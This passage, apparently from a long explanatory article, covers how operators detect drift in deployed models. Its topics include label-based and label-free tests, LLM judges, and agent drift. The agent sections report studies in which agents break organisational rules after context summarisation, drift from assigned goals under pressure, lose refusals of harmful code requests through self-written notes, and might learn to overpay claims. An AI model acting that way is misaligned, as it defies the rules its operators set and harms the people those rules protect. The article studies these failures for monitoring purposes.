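Podkopaev and Ramdas's test also works when labels arrive late and in batches. The limit on false alarms still holds, but the test can't count errors that nobody has found yet. If the insurer had no audit and learned the correct answers after 90 days, a rise to 8% would go unnoticed for about 94 days and cause about 28,000 extra errors. By then, the insurer may have replaced the model, in which case the alarm would be about a version no longer in use.

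Late labels can also cause false alarms if some kinds of case take longer to resolve than others. Suppose three quarters of claims are simple, close within a week and have an error rate of 2%, while the rest are disputed, close after six months and have an error rate of 14%. In the first months after launch, the insurer sees only the simple claims and records 2%. When the disputed claims start to close, the recorded rate climbs to the overall rate of 5%, and any of the detectors above would treat this as a decline. The insurer can avoid the mistake by comparing claims of the same age, for example the error rate recorded for January's claims after 30 days with the rate recorded for February's after 30 days.

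### Labels that depend on the model's decisions

A more serious failure occurs when the model's decisions determine which cases get a label, as they do for the adjusters' findings. Suppose an employee raises the cut-off for referrals, as in the earlier example. The model then refers 400 claims a day, of which 50 are needless, and misses 750 of the 1,100 that need investigation. Its error rate, measured from the adjusters' findings, falls from 20% to 12.5%, but its total errors rise from 500 to 800 a day. A CUSUM fed those findings would stay at zero, and ADWIN would report an improvement.

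Decisions can also change the outcome. Imagine a hospital model that correctly flags 100 patients who are about to deteriorate. The staff treat them and 40 stay well. In the records those 40 look like false alarms, so the model appears to be right 60% of the time, and that figure will fall if the staff get better at preventing deterioration.

More data of the same kind doesn't help in either case. The insurer can rely on its random audit, which covers both piles. It can also audit one pile more heavily, as long as it weights each error by the number of claims each audited claim represents. In normal times, it might audit 50 of the 1,000 referred claims and 50 of the 9,000 passed as routine. Each audited claim then represents 20 claims in the first pile or 180 in the second. If the auditors find ten errors among the referred claims and two among the routine ones, the estimate is 10 × 20 +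 2 × 180 = 560 errors a day. A single error more or less among the routine claims would change that estimate by 180, so the insurer should probably put more of its audits there. For the hospital, weighting isn't enough, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. The hospital would have to withhold some alerts at random, which may be unethical.

The standard that auditors apply can drift too. To detect this in language-model judges, Li keeps a fixed set of human-scored items and has the current judge rescore some of them at regular intervals. The product being monitored can't affect those scores, so a change in them must come from the judge. In all 60 test runs in which Li replaced the judge with another version, the method attributed the change to the judge. An insurer could do the same with human auditors by slipping old, carefully settled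 claims into the daily sample.

### How detectors perform on synthetic and real data

Researchers usually compare detectors on synthetic streams, because they know when the change occurred and can count early, late and missing alarms. Most comparisons come from people proposing their own detector. Pears and Sakthithasan, for instance, report fewer false detections than ADWIN and a competitive rate of true ones. Farran's monitor matched the strongest alternatives in detection rate on a standard synthetic benchmark, but took much longer when the change affected only part of the input space. On Li's data, a carefully tuned Page–Hinkley test kept its false alarms within the limit but detected a real shift towards leniency in the judge only 8% of the time. These results don't establish a best detector, but they suggest that a low false-alarm rate means little without knowing how often the detector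 misses real changes.

On real data, the date of the change is often unknown, and there may not have been one. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) monitors models that predict which American homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, and a model can underestimate the total while still ranking the loans as well as before. The paper therefore tests the number of early repayments separately from the relation between the model's scores and repayments. One model was left unchanged after 2015 and monitored from January 2016. The first alarm about the number came in January 2018, and the first about the relation came in April 2018. In simulations where the relation did not change, the second test raised an alarm in fewer than 2% of runs of the same length, so the April alarm was probably not a false one, but we don't know how late it came.

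Good results on synthetic data may not carry over to real data. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) attached a betting-type test to software that continuously corrects forecasts of things like weather, electricity use and road traffic. On synthetic streams of independent results, the test raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. On the real streams, it raised an alarm in every one of 135 runs, where its nominal 5% limit would allow about seven.

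The real streams may have contained some drift, so some of these alarms may have been correct. But Han and Qu also ran the complete software on artificial data with no drift, and it raised an alarm in all 60 runs. The guarantee requires that the order of the results carries no information, but in this system each forecast covered 96 time steps and overlapped almost entirely with the next, and the software kept adjusting itself in response to the results. Other sequential detectors did no better on the same data. Each alarm also triggered an adjustment meant to help the software adapt, and on the weather data these adjustments made the errors grow out of control in all six runs with two of the three forecasting models.

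This was a single system. An insurer that audits claims at random is in a better position because its samples don't overlap, but its results can still be related, for example when one storm produces hundreds of similar claims or one tired auditor checks a whole day's sample. Han and Qu recommend that anyone who claims such a guarantee publish how often the deployed detector fires on clean data, along with a test of the same software on data where nothing changes. Similarly, before relying on an alarm, the insurer can replay the audits from a period it has good reason to believe was stable and count how often the alarm would have gone off.

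## Detecting change before the correct answers are known

Label-based detectors such as CUSUM can't raise an alarm until someone has checked some of the model's answers. The insurer has the claim files and the model's answers as soon as the model has sorted the day's claims, so it can test both for changes that evening. These tests don't need auditors, but some harmful changes can't be detected in either the files or the answers.

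### Why some changes stay hidden

Suppose the same 10,000 claims arrive in two versions of the same day. In the first, nothing has changed and the model makes 500 errors. In the second, the new regulation on storm claims has just taken effect, so 300 claims that were routine yesterday need investigation and the model makes 800 errors. The model gives the same answers in both versions because it applies the same fixed rule f to the same claims.

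A monitor without labels has to calculate its alarm from the inputs x₁, …, xₙ and the answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). These are identical in the two versions, so

P(alarm after the new regulation) = P(alarm when nothing has changed)

The right-hand side is the monitor's false-alarm rate. A monitor that raises a false alarm on 5% of days will still raise an alarm on 5% of days after the regulation, by chance. Analysing more claims or using a better formula makes no difference. The model's confidence doesn't help either, because the model calculates it from the same inputs. A real regulation might lead customers to submit different claims, and a monitor could detect that reaction.

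An operator can learn more from unlabelled inputs by making assumptions about how the world changes. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that old labelled cases and new unlabelled inputs determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new inputs only if those assumptions leave a single possible P(Y|X), the probability of each correct answer given the input.

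One such assumption is covariate shift, which means that P(Y|X) is the same as before. The insurer can then apply the old error rate for each kind of claim to the new mix. When unfamiliar claims go from 10% to 40% of the total, this gives the correct overall error rate, 8%, without new labels. The calculation needs old labels for every kind of claim that now arrives. Label shift is another assumption, with its own calculation. Garg and colleagues construct an example in which the same new inputs fit both assumptions but the model's error rate is different under each, so no method can be right in both cases.

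### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The population stability index (PSI) measures how much the mix of cases has changed. The analyst sorts cases into categories and compares each category's share in the reference period, pᵢ, with its current share, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

For the rise in unfamiliar claims,

PSI = (0.4 − 0.1) ln(0.4/0.1) + (0.6 − 0.9) ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.416 + 0.122 ≈ 0.54

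A common rule of thumb treats a PSI above 0.25 as a major change. The same calculation for other changes at the insurer gives:

| Change | PSI | Errors per day |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar claims go from 10% to 40% | 0.54 | 500 → 800 |
| After a hailstorm, dented cars go from 10% to 30% | 0.27 | 500 → 500 |
| Fraudsters switch to small claims with photographs, which go from 20% to 22% | 0.002 | 500 → up to 700 |
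| A regulation changes the correct answer for storm claims | 0 | 500 → 800 |

The PSI for the regulation is zero because every qᵢ equals its pᵢ. The insurer would therefore investigate the harmless hailstorm and ignore both the fraud and the regulation if it followed the rule of thumb. Chance can also raise PSI. With ten equally common categories and only 100 claims from each period, PSI averages nearly 0.2 even when nothing has changed.

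The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test suits a single numerical feature, such as the amount claimed. For every amount, it compares the share of old claims below that amount with the share of new claims below it, and uses the largest gap. If 60% of old claims were below $1,000 and 45% of new ones are, the largest gap is at least 15 percentage points. With 10,000 claims from each period, a gap of about 1.9 points is significant at the 5% level, so a large insurer will get alarms about tiny changes. With 100 claims from each period, the gap must be about 19 points to be significant.

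Testing features one at a time can miss a change in how they combine. Suppose new customers used to make small claims and old customers large ones, and now it is the other way round. If the groups are the same size, neither the mix of customers nor the mix of amounts has changed. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases. It gives each pair of cases a similarity score, which is close to 1 for nearly identical cases and falls towards 0 as they become more different. Then

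MMD² = average similarity among old cases + average similarity among new cases − 2 × average similarity between old and new cases

If both sets come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. To judge whether a larger result could be due to chance, the analyst pools the cases, shuffles the labels "old" and "new" perhaps 1,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled data gives a result at least as large as the original.

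The analyst can also compare whole cases by training a classifier on half the data to tell old cases from new ones, then testing it on the other half. If the two periods are alike, the classifier will be right about half the time. After the rise in unfamiliar claims, a classifier that calls every unfamiliar claim new and every familiar claim old would be right 65% of the time. After the new regulation, the classifier would still be right only half the time.

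Running many of these tests causes many false alarms. An insurer that tests 200 features every day at the 5% level can expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms a day. Dividing the 5% among the 200 tests (the Bonferroni correction) limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% a day, which could still mean false alarms on about 18 days a year. It also increases the gap needed to trigger the KS test from 1.9 to 3.0 points. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends methods that instead limit the proportion of alarms that are false.

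### Watching the model's answers

Changes in a model's answers are often easier to detect than changes in its inputs, because a claim file may have hundreds of features and the answer is just "routine" or "investigate". The answers can also reveal a change in the system itself. When the employee raised the cut-off, referrals fell from 1,000 to 400 a day while the claims stayed the same. The daily number of referrals normally varies by about 30 by chance, so a drop of 600 is far too large to be chance. But the PSI of the answers is only 0.06, so an insurer relying on the rule of thumb would take no action.

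If the insurer can assume label shift, the number of referrals also shows how many claims need investigation. At launch the model referred 800 of the 1,100 claims that needed investigation and 200 of the 8,900 routine ones. If y claims now need investigation, the expected number of referrals is

(800/1,100) y + (200/8,900) (10,000 − y)

If referrals rise to 1,775 a day, y is about 2,200. Dolin and colleagues describe this approach, called Black Box Shift Estimation. If the 775 extra referrals are honest claims that happen to look suspicious, the assumption is false and all of them could be needless.

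Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, an early comparison of these methods, tested them on two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals. The researchers simulated ten kinds of change, including added noise, rotated images and the removal of examples of one category. They varied how many images were affected and how many new images the tests received. These are the shares of changes that three of the methods detected:

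| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on the raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier trained to distinguish old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the output probabilities, which every such model already produces, worked best overall. It detected 82% of the large changes with 100 images, but only 54% of the small ones even with 10,000.

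The tests also flagged harmless changes. In one experiment, the old images showed objects turned by up to 175 degrees and the new ones showed them from the other side. The tests clearly detected the difference, but the model was as accurate as before. The tests also flagged the official split of the digit collection into training and test sets, which should be random, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

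To find out whether a change is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest using the old-versus-new classifier to pick the cases that look most clearly new, and having a person label only those. In the experiments, this meant labeling between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of the images. If the insurer's auditors checked 100 unfamiliar claims, they would find about 14 errors. That would be good evidence that the model does badly on unfamiliar claims, though not an estimate of its overall error rate.

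### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many models attach a confidence to each answer, such as 90% for "routine". Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at other levels. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so an operator could estimate accuracy without knowing the correct answers. But neural networks are often overconfident, and a network calibrated on old data may not be calibrated on new data.

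Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which doesn't require the confidence to be calibrated in this sense:

1. On old labelled cases, measure the model's error rate.
2. Find the threshold t for which the same share of those cases have a confidence below t.
3. On new cases, use the share with a confidence below t as the estimated error rate.

If the claims model is wrong on 5% of the old claims, and 5% of the old claims have a confidence below 0.70, the insurer sets t = 0.70. If 8% of new claims later fall below 0.70, the estimated error rate is 8%. The low-confidence claims don't have to be the wrong ones, as long as the share of claims below the threshold stays equal to the error rate. A model that is always overconfident by the same amount causes no problem, because the threshold will be higher too.

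The method fails when the relation between confidence and accuracy changes. Suppose the model gets 14% of unfamiliar claims wrong but gives only 6% of them a confidence below t. The overall share below t at launch is 5%, so about 4.9% of familiar claims must fall below t. When unfamiliar claims rise to 40% of the total, the estimate becomes 0.6 × 4.9% + 0.4 × 6% ≈ 5.3%, while the true error rate is 8%. Under the new regulation, no confidence changes, so the estimate stays at 5%.

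In Garg and colleagues' experiments on images and text, ATC usually came closer to the true accuracy than the alternatives. One alternative was average confidence, and another was to train two models on the same data and use the rate at which they disagree as the error rate. The average gaps between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, included:

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models | ATC |
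|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs for ImageNet, a large image collection | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Unfamiliar types of living things | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Unfamiliar types of objects | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The researchers got these results after rescaling the confidences to fit old labelled data, which usually improved the estimates. In the last two rows, the models had been trained on the broad categories but not on these particular types within them. An estimate that is off by 18 points is of little use to an insurer that wants to notice a rise from 5% to 8%, and the insurer most needs a reliable estimate when cases are unfamiliar.

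### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

Few studies have tested these monitors on a real change with a known date. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) did so in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020. Their model was designed to detect 14 conditions. The change was the arrival of COVID-19, which brought in many patients with an unusual pattern in their lungs, while fewer people came to hospital for other reasons.

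The researchers repeatedly compared samples of 500 images from different months by applying MMD to a compressed version of each image together with the model's outputs. They also tracked AUROC, which measures how well the model ranked patients. AUROC stayed roughly steady through the first wave of COVID-19, but the drift test flagged both the arrival of the disease and the end of the wave, each after a delay.

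Kore and colleagues conclude that operators need to monitor inputs because tracking performance alone misses drift. The result is also consistent with the tests having detected an obvious change that did the model no measurable harm, which would weaken the case for input monitoring. The steady AUROC doesn't settle which explanation is right. It is an average over 14 conditions, and when the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites in a separate experiment, scores for individual conditions moved more than the averages. The "correct" answers also came from software that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and that software could have become less accurate during the pandemic.

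The researchers also created artificial changes, using samples of 4,000 images. Replacing 5% of a sample with patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but with patients over 65 they had to replace 30%. They could not explain the difference. When they added more men, samples of 500 images never produced a significant result, and samples of 4,000 produced one only when the added men made up 40% of the sample. A clinic that takes 20 X-rays a day would need 200 days to collect 4,000.

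Input monitoring can also help correct audits, even when it doesn't detect harm directly. Kore and colleagues point out that an audit can become misleading if its sample no longer matches the population. Suppose the insurer's auditors always check 90 familiar claims and 10 unfamiliar ones. When unfamiliar claims rise to 40% of the total, the auditors still find an average of five errors in 100, while the true rate has risen to 8%. The change in inputs shows that the insurer needs to give the 10 unfamiliar claims more weight or check more unfamiliar claims.

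### Separating harmful changes from harmless ones

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of monitoring in chest radiography, asks what an operator should do when different monitors disagree. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing separately for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. In the second test, the operator chooses the largest acceptable loss, τ, and raises an alarm only with good evidence that

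accuracy before − accuracy now > τ

With τ set at one percentage point, the insurer would ignore the hailstorm and act on a rise in errors from 5% to 8%.

In their framework, the performance test runs only after another test has found a change in the data. An insurer that used only input tests for that first step would never check the model's performance after the new regulation. Dolin and colleagues avoid this by including a test for concept drift, but both that test and the performance test need labels. They argue for the framework but report no experiments. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment.

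In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two kinds of change automatically, with a betting test like those used on error rates. Once the correct answer for a case arrives, the method measures the prediction's error and ranks it among the errors from earlier cases. The method bets against all ranks being equally likely, as they would be if nothing had changed.

The ordinary version of this test, a conformal test martingale, reacts to harmless changes and can miss harmful ones. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the test missed a change that cut accuracy by more than ten percentage points in most runs, even when the change came shortly after monitoring began. When the change was there from the start, the test could not detect it because all the cases it compared already reflected the change.

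Prinster and colleagues use a second monitor that looks only at inputs. When it detects a change, the main monitor gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, so it compares each new error with what the old data would predict for the new mix of cases. If only the input monitor reacts, the method treats the change as harmless. If only the main monitor reacts, that suggests concept drift. If both react, that suggests a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct, but covariate shift and concept drift occurring together, as they probably did in the sepsis case, would look the same.

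In one experiment on US medical spending survey data, the researchers made a harmless change to the mix of people after 500 cases. The ordinary test raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. The weighted test detected harmful concept drift after an average of 116 cases, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which has a similar guarantee. It was also more than three times as fast on two other datasets. Most of this advantage disappeared under a weaker guarantee that limits only how often false alarms occur. The weighted test then needed 102 cases against 111 on the survey data, and there was no real difference on bicycle hire data.

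The insurer could not replace its audit with this method, because the main monitor needs the correct answer for each case. "Harmless" also has a narrow meaning here, because the models in these experiments gave a range for each prediction, which the method could widen when cases became harder. The claims model has no range to widen, since it can answer only "routine" or "investigate". If unfamiliar claims rose to 40%, the weighted monitor's expected error rate would be 8%, so it might not raise an alarm when the actual rate reached that level.

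### Replaying prompts and tracking output statistics

Dolin and colleagues leave language models out of their framework, partly because the models' outputs vary at random and the prompts change over time. An operator can avoid the changing prompts by replaying the same saved prompts every day, just as the insurer can rerun old claims to see whether its system has changed.

The operator first has to measure how much the answers vary by chance. Chen and colleagues found that 7% of answers from one version of GPT-3.5 changed by chance. At that rate, an operator who replays 200 prompts should expect about 14 changed answers, give or take four. The update they studied changed 27% of answers, which would be 54 of the 200. An alarm set at 25 changed answers would easily have detected the update and would seldom have gone off by chance. To tell whether the new answers are worse, the operator also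 needs a correct answer or an automatic check for each saved prompt, such as whether the code runs.

Replay can miss faults that affect only some users. If a service sends 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, as Anthropic's did at first in August 2025, only about one or two prompts in a replay of 200 will be misrouted. A later error in Claude Code appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, so a set of short prompts would never have triggered it. The operator also has to send the prompts through the same servers, harness and settings that customers use.

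Simple statistics on live answers cover everyone's requests. An operator can measure how often the model refuses, how long its answers are, how many follow the required format, and how often it chooses each label. Within minutes, such measurements would have revealed the shorter answers and broken formats in Chen and colleagues' tests. But if a model starts passing 200 suspicious claims and referring 200 innocent ones instead, the number of referrals stays the same, so that count would not reveal the errors.

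Live statistics can also change because users have started asking for different things. Replay helps to distinguish the two causes. If live answers become shorter and the replayed ones do not, the users' requests have probably changed. Neither method would detect the effect of the new regulation on storm claims. The saved claims would still be paired with the old answers, so the replay would even give a perfect score to decisions that were now wrong.

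### Using another model as a judge

An operator can have a language-model judge read each answer and mark it as acceptable or not. For an agent, the judge may need to read the record of the whole run. Its verdicts arrive in seconds and can cover every case, but they are only substitutes for correct labels. Suppose the judge flags 70% of the claims model's wrong answers and also flags 3% of the right ones. If the model is wrong on 5% of claims, the judge flags

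0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 3% ≈ 6.4%

of all answers. If the model's error rate rises to 8%, the judge flags 8.4%, so a real rise of three points looks like a rise of two.

A judge is also a deployed model, and its provider may update it without notice. Its standards can then change while the claims model stays the same:

| Judge | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | All answers flagged at a 5% error rate | All answers flagged at an 8% error rate |
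|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 70% | 6.4% | 8.4% |
| Stricter after an update | 6% | 70% | 9.2% | 11.1% |
| More lenient after an update | 3% | 40% | 4.9% | 6.0% |

If the judge becomes stricter, a stable model appears to get worse. A more lenient judge can make a worsening model appear to improve slightly. For example, the share of answers the judge flags might fall from 6.4% to 6.0% while the model's error rate rises from 5% to 8%.

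To detect such changes, the operator needs a fixed sample of human-scored answers, like the one Li uses. Suppose the insurer keeps 500 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The original judge flags about 15 of the right answers and 70 of the wrong ones. An updated judge that flags 30 of the right answers has clearly become stricter, and one that flags only 40 of the wrong answers has become more lenient. The insurer can also use these rates to correct the judge's figures:

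true error rate = (share flagged − share of right answers flagged) / (share of wrong answers flagged − share of right answers flagged)

For the stricter judge, this gives (9.2% − 6%) / (70% − 6%) = 5%, so the claims model has not changed. The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at about the same rates on live answers as on the sample. A sample full of water-damage claims is little use for estimating how well the judge assesses a new kind of fraud.

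A judge can sometimes detect a change in P(Y|X) that no test on inputs and outputs could reveal, because the operator can tell it what the correct answer now depends on. If the insurer adds the new regulation to the judge's instructions, the judge may flag many of the 300 wrongly passed storm claims on the first day. If nobody updates the instructions, it will probably approve them all. The judge can also share the claims model's mistakes. If its instructions include the adjusters' past decisions as examples, it may well approve the needless investigations in the overzealous district. People from outside the claims office therefore need to score the fixed sample, and rescore it whenever the rules change.

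## How agents change behaviour while their weights stay fixed

The claims model bases each answer on one file and starts afresh with the next. An agent's next action depends on its context, which is the text the harness currently gives the model. That text includes the agent's instructions, earlier actions and tool results, and it changes at every step. The agent can therefore act differently at step 300 than at step 3, even with the same weights and harness. Agent drift occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away from its instructions or its earlier conduct, within a run or between runs.

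Suppose the insurer has an agent that pays claims, and tells it to get an adjuster's approval for any payment above $5,000. Its behaviour could drift for three reasons:

- The context grows within a run. After 200 claims, the approval rule is one line in a very long record, and the harness may have shortened that record to save space.
- The agent carries notes from one run to the next. If it writes down that adjusters always approve water damage, it may stop asking them.
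- A tool or website changes. If the bank's payment page gains a second confirmation button, an agent that presses only the first will report payments that never went through.

Engineers can cause similar symptoms by changing the harness, as happened at Anthropic with Claude Code, but in those cases a specific person made the change on a specific date.

### Telling drift from random variation

An agent's output varies by chance, like any language model's, and one different choice early in a run can change everything that follows. A single bad run is therefore poor evidence of drift. To check for drift, the insurer needs to run the agent many times from the same starting point, in a test copy of its office where no real money moves.

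Suppose an agent with an empty context handles 90 of 100 test claims correctly. The insurer then repeats the 100 claims, but begins each run with the context of an agent that has already worked a long day. If the long context makes no difference, the gap between the two counts has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 100 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 4.2 claims

A second count of 86 could easily be due to chance, but a count of 70 would probably reflect a real drop. To find the cause, the insurer can start with an empty context, no notes and a saved copy of the bank's website, then add the long context, the notes or the live website in separate tests.

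The drift experiments below all used simulated or fixed environments, so they can test the effects of context and memory but not the effects of a changing website.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

In *Technical Report*, a study of goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four language models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. They gave the agent a goal in its system prompt, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then showed the agent emails and news articles in favour of a competing goal, such as profit, none of which ordered it to change course.

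The researchers measured the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, first in a run without pressure (φ_b) and then in a run with it (φ_e):

goal drift = φ_b − φ_e, or 0 if the result is negative

If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2. The scores were averaged over 20 pairs of runs. Negative differences count as zero, so random variation alone gives an average slightly above zero. Very low scores are therefore weak evidence of drift.

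After 30 simulated quarters, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal. Adding a few sentences to the system prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only" goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

A harder test used the stronger prompt but told the agent to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Most agents drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. In 240 runs, some with a profit phase of more than 90,000 tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks and only occasionally failed to sell some of its old ones. The other agents also drifted more by failing to sell stocks than by buying the wrong ones.

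To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single meaningless message of the same length. Drift fell sharply in most cases, so length alone explains little of it. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This is only suggestive evidence that agents tend to copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

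These models were from 2024 and faced more persistent pressure than most real agents would. Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare newer models, because it was already too easy for the best of the four.

### Conversations that settle at a stable level

Small departures from an instruction don't necessarily keep accumulating. If each turn of a conversation adds one unit of deviation and removes none, the total after ten turns is ten. If each turn also removes a fifth of the existing deviation, the total levels off at five, because at that point each turn removes as much as it adds.

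Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that real conversations follow the second pattern. They had three small or medium-sized open models play customers of a shop or an airline, each with a fixed goal. At every turn they compared the model's probabilities for the next token, q(y), with those of GPT-4.1, p(y), which stood in for a customer who keeps to the goal:

D = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) )

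D is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. It stayed within a fairly narrow range from early to late turns. Reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average D by 6% to 12%, and a language-model judge's rating of the answers rose from about 2.8 to about 3.4 out of 5.

The researchers also claim to have found a force that pulls D back towards its usual level, but their data fit plain random variation about as well. In a separate writing task, they plotted the change in D from one turn to the next against its current value, and found that high values tended to fall. The same happens with any number that varies at random around a fixed level μ. Its expected change is μ − D, a line with a slope of −1, and four of their six estimated slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.25.

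Either explanation is evidence against growing drift, but only in short conversations with simulated customers. Drift can also remain stable at a bad level, as the judge's ratings without reminders show. These models differ from GPT-4.1 from the first turn, and that constant difference could hide the loss of a single important instruction.

### Rules that disappear from summaries

When an agent's context nears its limit, many harnesses use a language model to summarise the older part and then discard the original. This is called compaction. A summary written to keep the work going may leave out a rule that doesn't apply to the current step.

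Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often this leads an agent to break the rule. Each test gave the agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, followed by a long stretch of harmless work. Then came a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Software checked the action itself, for example the address on the email. Seven models each went through nine tasks three times under every condition:

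| Condition | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule still in the context | 0% |
| Older context summarised | 30% |
| Older context summarised, rule put back word for word | 0% |

Violation rates after summarising ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In a further test, repeated summarising raised the violation rate to 78% after four rounds.

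The missing rule, not the length of the record, caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke no rules with a long, unsummarised context. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left the rule out, and in none when Chen restored it to the same summary. The choice of summariser affected the violation rate more than the choice of agent. Three agents broke the rules in 7% to 13% of runs when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek or Claude wrote them.

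Violations rose most for rules specific to one organisation, by 50 percentage points, compared with six for general safety norms such as not deleting a production database. Models often follow those norms without being told. The insurer's approval rule is specific to its organisation, and compliance with a similar spending limit fell by 43 points in the tests. The insurer could protect its rule by putting it in the system prompt, if the harness never summarises that part, or by having the harness reinsert it after every summary. Reinserting a rule took about 47 tokens and did not stop agents from doing permitted work.

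We can't infer from the 30% how often deployed agents break rules, because every test ended with a request to break one and the summaries had a tight word limit. In a separate comparison, agents broke rules in 7% of runs with summaries of up to 300 words, and in 28% of runs with summaries of 15 words.

### Agents that learn from their own notes

Some agents write down lessons after each task and read them before the next, so they can improve without any change to their weights. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that such lessons often help at first and then do harm. In an online shopping simulation, an agent succeeded in 20% of tasks without memory, 64% with lessons from eight examples, and 20% with lessons from 128 examples.

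They also tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The model had solved all 19 without memory. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and updated them after each puzzle. After ten rounds of this, it solved only about 53%. (The paper's abstract says that it *failed* on 54%, which doesn't match the results.) Some of these puzzles might have gone wrong on a second attempt anyway, because the researchers had picked ones that the model had already solved. Ten repeated runs on a larger set of 33 solvable puzzles allow a fairer comparison:

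| GPT-5.4 | Average solved per run | Standard deviation between runs | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 5.4 points | 33 of 33 |
| Memory after the first round | 55.1% | 4.9 points | 22 of 33 |
| Memory after the tenth round | 38.5% | 5.3 points | 20 of 33 |

The average fell by 3.4 points after the first round, which could be chance. By the tenth round it had fallen by 20 points, nearly four times the standard deviation of a single run, and chance can't plausibly explain a drop that large in an average of ten runs. The last column shows that after one round the model failed 11 of the puzzles every time, which is barely visible in the average.

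Most of the damage came from rewriting old lessons. In another test on such puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored 43% when it could edit its lessons, 64% when it could only add and delete them, and 77% when it kept full records of past tasks instead. Memory itself can be very useful. In a simulation of household chores, full records raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 54% to 90%. Keeping full records may not work for long, though. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, cites evidence that letting memory grow without limit also harms agents, because errors spread through what they have stored.

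More capable models had the same problem when they managed their own notes. GPT-5.5 went from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, still above its 40% without memory. Falls from a peak look larger than they are, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. Many existing tests would miss such a decline, since they check only whether an agent can recall a fixed history, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out.

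An agent's notes can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B draw up strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. The agent then refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the share of such requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The comparison doesn't show whether these particular strategies caused the change or whether any long block of coding advice would have.

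Shao and colleagues also describe how a service agent could learn that refunds lead to good ratings and start offering refunds nobody had requested. The insurer's agent could learn to overpay claims in the same way.

The evidence for growing drift and the evidence for stability conflict less than they seem to. Agents in these experiments mostly followed an instruction that was prominent and still in their context, and every model in Chen's main test always did. Drift appeared when the instruction was no longer in the context, when the context was full of contrary examples, or when the agent kept rewriting its own notes. Long runs are risky mainly because they make these conditions more likely. None of these studies observed deployed agents, so it is unknown how often these conditions occur in them.

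### The Agent Stability Index

A more alarming picture comes from Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, who reports that drift reduced the rate of successful tasks from 87.3% to 50.6%. The paper proposes an Agent Stability Index made up of 12 measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfectly stable:

| Group | Weight | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of responses | 30% | Similarity of answers to equivalent requests; similarity of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
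| Use of tools | 25% | Which tools the agent chooses; in what order; with what settings |
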